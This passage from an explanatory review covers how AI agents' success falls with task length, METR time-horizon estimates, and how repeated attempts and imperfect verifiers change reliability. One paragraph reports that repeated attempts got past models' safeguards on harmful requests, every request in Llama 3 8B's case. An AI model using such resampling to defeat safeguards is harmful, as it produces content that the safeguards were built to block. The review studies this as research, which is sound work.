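Models might become less accurate over a long task because long conversations are harder to handle, or because their earlier mistakes cause new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one they had written, so that they could control the share of wrong answers. When the record was entirely correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3,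 lost almost no accuracy. As the researchers added more wrong answers to the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the very large models.

Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when the text it is continuing already contains its own mistakes. They suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes.

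Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because there are no earlier mistakes to influence the model. If one mistake fails the whole task, as in the count that Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, self-conditioning doesn't affect the success rate. It matters in tasks where the model could have recovered, because one mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed attempts at three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled this pattern. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These shares depend on judgements about what caused each failure, so they are much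 weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

### What thinking changed

Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before each answer. In this mode they no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. An experiment gives the second reason some support, because a model without thinking lasted longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns. Removing earlier turns works for a running total because each step depends only on the latest total and the new input.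 It is riskier for an agent halfway through a software project, which may still need details from the first half.

Thinking also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. The researchers gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list on which the final total was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried couldn't get past six words. With thinking, these were the results in 2025:

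| Model | Steps in one turn, at 80% success |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Developers have since replaced all four models. Under the p^n formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, compared with one in 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates exclude mistakes that a model fixed along the way, because only the final total counted. The lengths are approximate because each frontier model had only 20 to 50 runs, which leaves a typical error of 6 to 9 percentage points in a success rate of 80%.

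A model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel instead of step by step, so the researchers repeated the test with a chain of small matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe is harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar. Without written reasoning the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, but with it they could multiply many more.

Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often have several correct plans.

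### Catching mistakes

Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps, and a checker catches and corrects 90% of those errors before the next step. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the 50% length (the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time) rises from 69 to about 693. Reducing the model's own error rate to 0.1% would have the same effect. In general, if e is the error rate per step and c is the share of errors caught, the 50% length is about 0.69 / (e(1 − c)), so catching half of the errors doubles it.

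This assumes that the checker never damages correct work. If it also spoiled one correct step in 200, the error rate would be about 0.6% and the 50% length would be only 116 steps. A model checking its own work is prone to this. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn, the Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

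Catching errors immediately only slows the exponential decline, whereas going back to fix older mistakes can change its shape. Miranda proposes a process with two states, on track and off track, in which a model that is off track has some chance of recovering at each step. If the model goes off track on 1% of steps and, once off, recovers on 10%, it will be on track about 91% of the time however long the task is. With the same error rate but no recovery, its chance of still being on track after a thousand steps would be close to zero.

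Miranda reports no measurements but suggests fitting both models to data from a language model working with a strict checker, such as the one in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Which model fits will depend on the work. A programmer can repair a bug fifty steps later, but an agent that has paid the wrong supplier may not get the money back. Even a small rate of permanent mistakes brings back the exponential decline, though a slower one.

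### Clusters of errors

Estimates of success on long tasks based on average step accuracy can be badly wrong if errors cluster. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right on average. If its errors are independent, it completes 37% of hundred-step tasks without a mistake. If they come in runs of ten, a new run starts only about once in a thousand steps, and the model completes about 90% of the tasks without a mistake.

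Self-conditioning is one cause of clusters of errors. Another is a wrong assumption that the model then builds on, as in the conversations that Laban and colleagues studied. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting text as fluent and consistent with the wrong choice. Such a task fails once, at that choice, although someone marking each step will count dozens of errors.

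### Steps of unequal difficulty

When steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success is the product of their separate probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. One step that the model never gets right makes the product zero. If a task has 99 steps at 99.9% accuracy and one impossible step, the average step accuracy is 98.9%. Raising that average to the 100th power, as in the simple formula, gives a 33% chance of success. The actual chance is zero, and it would stay zero even if the other 99 steps were perfect.

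The p^n curve can also appear when chance plays no part in the attempts, if some steps are impossible for the model. A model might always succeed at 98% of the kinds of steps and always fail at the other 2%. If tasks draw their steps at random, the model will succeed on 0.98^n of tasks with n steps, so it will solve about half of the 34-step tasks. A model with a 2% chance of failing at every step would have the same curve. The first model fails the same tasks every time, as model A does, while the second may pass or fail any task. Success rates by task length can't distinguish the two, but repeated attempts at the same tasks can. GPT-5 always solved some of METR's tasks, never solved others and had mixed results on the rest, which suggests that both causes contributed.

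Arbuzov and colleagues use unequal difficulty to answer LeCun. They argue that most tokens are nearly certain, such as the second half of a common phrase, and that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. If an answer of n tokens has k key tokens, the chance that it is correct is about

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context.

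If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are always right, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9% as the text gets longer, accuracy still declines exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. Accuracy avoids exponential decline only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number does grow more slowly, because even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions. The 9% figure doesn't support this hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together on one benchmark, so their curves showing slower decline are based on argument, not fitted to data.

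### Chain-reaction machines

More recently, *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) measured reliability by number of steps. The model must write a program for Blender, a 3D graphics package, that builds a working chain-reaction machine. For example, a ball rolls down a ramp into a row of dominoes, which tips a seesaw. In one part of the benchmark, the model copies a machine with 4 to 13 stages from a picture. In another, it receives a list of 4 to 12 components and must work out how to arrange them.

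Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rates each segment of the chain from 0 to 10 based on how the component moves and whether it sets off the next one. The scores are averages of these ratings over all segments, not success rates. A program that won't run scores zero.

| Model, copying a machine from a picture | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI, a coding agent | 5.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, a coding agent | 4.08 |
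| GPT-6 Astra, one response | 2.47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one response | 1.84 |

Peng and colleagues scored the single-response programs after having a coding agent fix any technical errors that stopped them from running. Scores generally fell as the machines got longer. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra in one response and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored about a fifth of their scores on short machines. Fable 5.1 in one response dropped sharply at around five stages. GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI declined least and stayed fairly stable.

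Coding agents let a model run its program and repair it, which may let the model do longer tasks and could explain Astra's stability in Codex CLI. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair, since an agent may also use much more computing power on each machine, and Fable 5.1 declined steeply even with a coding agent. Astra may also have had an advantage because Peng and colleagues used it to design the component sequences and assemble the reference machines.

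If every stage of a machine had the same independent chance of working, the average score across stages wouldn't fall as the machine got longer. In a chain reaction, however, a failed stage stops everything after it. If each stage had the same chance of failing and everything after a failure scored zero, longer machines would have lower averages. But a 13-stage machine would still complete, on average, at least as many stages before failing as a 4-stage one, so its average score would be at least 4/13, or 31%, of the shorter machine's.

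A drop to about a fifth is larger than that. Crashes don't explain it, because all of Fable 5.1's programs ran in Claude Code. The figures are rough because there were only about ten machines of each length, but they suggest that the model also built individual stages and links less well when it had to fit more of them into one machine.

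## What is known about success at 80, 99 and 99.9 percent

A bug hunt or a research problem has no agreed number of steps, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures how success falls with task length by using the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The study was done at METR, which has since extended the measurements. Most public estimates of how long a task an agent can do come from METR's data, which supports a rough estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time and a rougher one for 80%, but no estimate for 99%.

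### From test runs to a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's suite of 228 tasks, which are grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program marks each attempt right or wrong.

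To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions as the agents and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. The human time is a measure of the task's size. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

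METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve gives the model's odds of success as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The number h is the 50% horizon, because the odds are 1 to 1 when t equals h. The slope, β, sets how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds of success. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, and gives each task from a large family less weight. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success probability:

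p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

The formula gives a 99.9% horizon as easily as a 50% one, but the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so changing one end also changes the other. Thomas Kwa pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that getting better at very hard tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon, because it makes the curve flatter.

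Critics also question what the human times represent. In the 2026 essay *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Kwa grants that top engineers would have been faster, but thinks measuring times consistently across tasks matters more than the exact convention used. He also warns against applying the numbers to other kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

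### A half-life for agents

METR's curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer but doesn't explain why. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggested an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are the time a human would take. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps.

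The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

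If the hazard is constant, the horizon at success probability p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at q. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 0.25 of the 50% horizon. The predicted ratio was 0.32, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, better for some models and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two. He left a formal comparison to others. His curve was a worse fit for the people METR had timed. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more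 than 20%.

### A hazard that falls

Hamilton (2026) made the formal comparison in January, using the Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for the time until a machine breaks or a patient dies:

chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale, λ, stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape, k, sets how the hazard changes during the task. When k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. When k is below 1, the hazard falls during the task in proportion to t^(k − 1). If k is 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of what it was after one hour.

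Every model Hamilton tested had a k below 1. For the leading models, k was between 0.6 and 0.9, and k was 0.37 for humans. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but k did not correlate with model size.

Ord changed his mind within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding an adjustable number to a curve never makes its best fit worse. He put the typical value of k at "about 0.6", the bottom of the range Hamilton's text gives for leading models.

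The fitted k for Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. The model had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which a k closer to the human value would explain exactly, yet its fitted k was like that of other models. Ord suspected that there was too little data on any one model to tell whether its k was different.

Hamilton may be right that the falling hazard is a sign that agents overcome problems as they go along, but these results can't establish it. They show only whether an attempt passed, not when it went wrong, so the hazard has to be inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths.

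Ord's 2025 essay had already described how the hazard can appear to fall when results from easier and harder tasks are combined, even if it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks, and a constant hazard would then predict 4% at ten hours. The agent would actually succeed on 25%, because almost all its successes at ten hours come from the easier tasks. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length, which is a reason to expect such mixing. The human value of 0.37 is even harder to interpret, because it combines people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty.

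### Three curves through the same point

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one. The Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the logistic for another seven, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference at high success rates.

The table extends each curve to higher success rates for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of ten hours. All the figures are calculated, not measured. The logistic slope of 0.87 is plausible for current models.

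| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 13 seconds |

On five-hour and twenty-hour tasks, the Weibull and logistic curves predict success rates within about one percentage point of each other. Their horizons differ by a factor of 6 at 99% success and by a factor of 19 at 99.9%. The gap keeps growing because each additional nine in the success rate divides the Weibull horizon by 46 and the logistic horizon by 14. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the horizons in the bottom rows of the table, which depend most on the choice of curve.

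Published figures for this gap vary. Hamilton writes that the Weibull horizon is 10 times shorter at one success rate and 100 times shorter at another, but both rates are printed as "99.9%", so at least one is a misprint. Ord gives a factor of 20 at 99%. The gap depends on the slopes fitted to each model, and the gaps in the table are smaller than both Hamilton's and Ord's figures suggest.

A sixfold difference in horizon can come from a very small difference in success rate. On three-minute tasks, the logistic curve in the table predicts 99% success and the Weibull predicts 97%. In a hundred such tasks, the logistic curve predicts one failure and the Weibull predicts three, but either number could easily occur by chance under either curve.

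Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance of the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### How failures on easy tasks distort the estimate

Even the 50% and 80% horizons depend on choices in the analysis. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested many of these choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Most of the tests used Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

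In one test, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 hours. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The cause is how heavily the fitting method penalizes unexpected results. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task and the model fails, that failure counts ten times as much against the curve as a failure at even odds. The method avoids this penalty by flattening the whole curve. A flatter curve predicts less success on short tasks and more on very long ones, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours that could correct the predictions for very long tasks. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen a model's 50% horizon.

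One of Barry's remedies was to multiply the predicted success probability by 0.995, so that even the easiest task has a 1 in 200 chance of failure. Barry did not choose the number with much care, but research suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If this 99.5% ceiling is real, no task is short enough for 99.9% success, so there is no 99.9% horizon. With the slope in the table unchanged, the 99% horizon would fall from three minutes to under a minute and a half.

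Barry also tried a Weibull curve, another curve with much thicker tails, and several methods that assume no particular formula. Across all of these, estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Barry compared the curves' predictions by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best, while the Weibull and METR's standard curve did about equally well. Nguyen and Fithian later found that the shared slope beat METR's method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

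If the shared slope is the best available description, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is a smaller fraction that is also the same for every model. Separate figures for each model at 80% would then add almost nothing to the ranking at 50%. The models' true slopes may still differ, and there may be too few tasks to measure each one well.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting method penalized steep curves, which made all its curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

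### Too few tasks and noisy times

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Leaving out tasks that METR has made public changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine-learning research problems accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at such problems.

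METR's published uncertainty accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite. Its software randomly samples task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

This range doesn't account for errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The recorded times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. The same noise lowers 80% horizons, since some tasks recorded as short are really long.

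To gauge the effect, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons moved and extrapolated back to no noise. With METR's standard curve, this lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40% and raised its 80% horizon by 10 to 20%, but Barry warns against taking the exact figures seriously. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that random error in the human times widens the uncertainty by only 14%. If every time is off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3. METR also ignores people who tried a task and failed. Counting them increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

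### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so "80% success" can mean two things. In a 2026 reanalysis of METR's work, Moss called them typical and marginal. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

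If a model has a 99%, 80% and 20% chance of success on three tasks of the same length, that length meets the typical standard for 80% reliability, because the middle task has an 80% chance. It fails the marginal standard, because the average chance is only 66%. The easy task can exceed 80% by at most 20 points, while the hard one can fall short by up to 80. At 50% success, easy and hard tasks balance and the two standards agree. The marginal figure is the relevant one for a user who gives the model whatever work comes up.

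Moss used a method from educational testing, which estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together, to measure how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. Because of this spread, the typical and marginal horizons differed widely. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one was under a minute, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

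Moss took METR's figure to be roughly the typical horizon. Kwa replied that it is closer to the marginal horizon, because METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones. Barry agreed with Moss that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. However, Barry's own, similar statistical model gave marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models, whereas Moss's were far shorter.

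Barry attributed the shorter horizons to Moss's use of tasks for which METR has only an expert's guess at the human time. Barry had used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. If a task listed at one hour really takes four, it will look unusually hard for a one-hour task, and the spread in difficulty will seem larger than it is. Moss accepted that this could be the cause. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings, so the problem is worst for the long tasks used to test the newest models.

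For a leading model of late 2025, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, and Moss estimated a marginal 80% horizon of about 5 minutes. Barry's results would suggest doubling METR's figure, to 84 minutes. So two careful analyses of overlapping data can differ more than tenfold at a success rate of only 80%, even when they use the same definition.

### Success rates on in-house work

AI companies have begun to publish success rates for the tasks that their researchers give to agents. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code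 to serve models to users.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI number includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for broken tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, was about four hours.

OpenAI's two success rates are at least consistent with Naam's estimate. A logistic curve through them, with each rate placed at the midpoint of its task-length band on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. But two points are too few to test the curve's shape, and the 80% figure is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the shorter band.

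Part of the gap between METR's figures and the companies' comes from how they measure time. METR times people who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the codebase may be up to ten times faster. Naam estimates the METR horizons of the newest models from their scores on other tests and finds gaps of 30 to 40 times, which he argues are too large for this difference alone to explain. He attributes the rest to real work being messier than METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to mark the result, while researchers inside a company often ask for work that has none of these features.

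### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR does not publish 99% horizons, and Kwa says they can't be estimated without much larger and better benchmarks. He estimates that a benchmark would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. The suite's 228 tasks range from one second to over 20 hours, which is about 16 doublings, with an average of about 14 tasks per doubling.

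Running the same tasks more often would not fill the gap. Three hundred attempts at 14 tasks can show how reliably a model does those 14, but users will bring other tasks, and the model may always fail some of them. Kwa wants diverse tasks because a narrow set could miss the type of task that the agent fails.

The tasks and their marking would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, a flawless model scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. Kwa calls for an error rate in the tasks far below 1%. The same faults would barely affect estimates of the 50% horizon.

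The tasks would also have to be short, and METR notes that very short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly harder for the models than a 2-minute one.

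When a model's success rate barely changes with task length, a small change in that rate can move its horizon a long way. Suppose a model succeeds on 99.1% of two-minute tasks and 98.9% of thirty-minute tasks, which puts its 99% horizon between those lengths. If its success rate rose by 0.2 percentage points at every length, the horizon would jump past 30 minutes, and if it fell by as much, the horizon would drop below two. Nguyen and Fithian similarly argue that, for older models, going from a 50% horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

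Extending METR's fitted curves to 99% success gives results that are hard to believe. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. The same calculation gives about 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a year older and has a 50% horizon a twelfth as long. Opus 4.6 would therefore be less reliable on short tasks than the older model. METR used a smaller set of tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the main reason for the result is that the curve for Opus 4.6 is flatter, and failures on a few easy tasks may have flattened it.

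METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, because those two have moved together. This is weak evidence, since METR reads both from the same two-parameter curve, which tends to make them move together whatever happens at 99%.

METR has since enlarged its test suite, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The additions include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help to measure the 50% horizons of the strongest models, for which the old tasks were too short. Measuring a 99% horizon would take hundreds of new short tasks, which a good model almost never fails. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing his curve from METR's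 at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally unrelated to one another.

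## What repeated attempts can and cannot fix

A user who needs a task done almost every time can use a model that succeeds less often by running it repeatedly, provided there is a way to pick out a correct attempt. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while software tests let some faulty programs through. Where no test exists, the user can take the most common answer, but this doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

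### Trying until a perfect verifier accepts

If the verifier never makes a mistake, the chance of solving a task within k attempts is pass@k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k. Raising this chance to 99% takes 7 attempts when p is 0.5, 44 when p is 0.1 and 459 when p is 0.01. When p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

To measure pass@k, an experimenter makes n attempts at a task, counts c successes, and works out how often a random choice of k of those attempts would include at least one success:

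pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) counts the possible choices, and C(n − c, k) counts those that contain only failures. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The coin-toss formula would give 67% for the measured rate of 20%. The coin-toss formula is too low on average, because underestimating p raises the predicted failure rate by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. The estimator based on counting choices is right on average, but it misses rare successes. A model with p = 0.001 has a 78% chance of failing 250 times in a row, in which case its estimated pass@k is zero for every k.

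In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used this estimator to study up to 10,000 attempts per problem, with models that developers have since replaced.

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests (competition programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
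| Pythia-160M on MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |

With 250 attempts at each problem, a much weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

The MATH result is the least useful of the three because the verifier was the answer key, which nobody has for a new problem. The verifier also checked only final answers, and a model as small as Pythia-160M can get some of those right by luck in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. But those solutions came from a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on school-level problems, so they don't show how Pythia-160M reached 57%.

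### Why benchmark averages rise so slowly

On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of having failed so far by 1 − p, so the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. Brown and colleagues found that the average failure rate over a benchmark often follows a power law instead, shrinking roughly in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is fixed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

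If a benchmark's tasks have success probabilities p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had p = 0.5, 9 attempts would leave only 0.2% unsolved.

The difference comes from the hardest tasks. After k attempts, the model has solved most tasks with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, so the unsolved share depends on how many tasks have p below about 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b when the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). The converse also holds under mild conditions. When b is below 1, the density of tasks grows without bound as p approaches zero, and further attempts go mostly to problems the model almost never solves.

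They checked this on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests from earlier research on whether repeated attempts could get past models' safeguards. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rates mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Attackers got past its safeguards on every request within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

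A benchmark's curve is therefore a poor guide to how much repetition helps on a particular task. On a task with p = 0.3, a model will almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts, even if the benchmark average has barely risen by then.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose one accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. On each attempt, the model gives a correct answer with probability p and a wrong answer that gets through with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer and the model starts again. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

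p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. The verifier multiplies the model's odds of being right by 1/f.

| Success probability, p | Correct if accepted, f = 0.1 | Correct if accepted, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
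| 50% | 91% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

A better model is valuable even when attempts are free. With f = 0.1, raising p from 10% to 50% cuts the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 47% to 9%.

Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that accepts a share c of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by c/f, so rejecting half of all correct answers only halves those odds. The main effect is that more attempts are needed. Brown and colleagues found this fault in the CodeContests tests. On 35 of the 122 problems they could check, the tests failed at least one solution that the benchmark listed as correct.

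*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of wrongly accepted answers using two sets of simple Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each set has a short list of original tests and a much longer list that other researchers added later. The paper used the original tests as the verifier and the longer list to determine which answers were correct. In one problem, the program must return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's code also turned every decimal into a whole number, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

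Programs from weaker models more often passed the original tests but failed the longer list. This follows from the formula even if the tests catch the same share of every model's mistakes, because a model with a lower p makes more mistakes, so more go undetected. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they tried, because their programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's unchecked programs.

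The ceiling also gets worse in practice, because a benchmark contains tasks with different values of p. Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this using measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply the following:

| Attempt | Tasks on which the tests first accept a program | Share of those programs that are correct |
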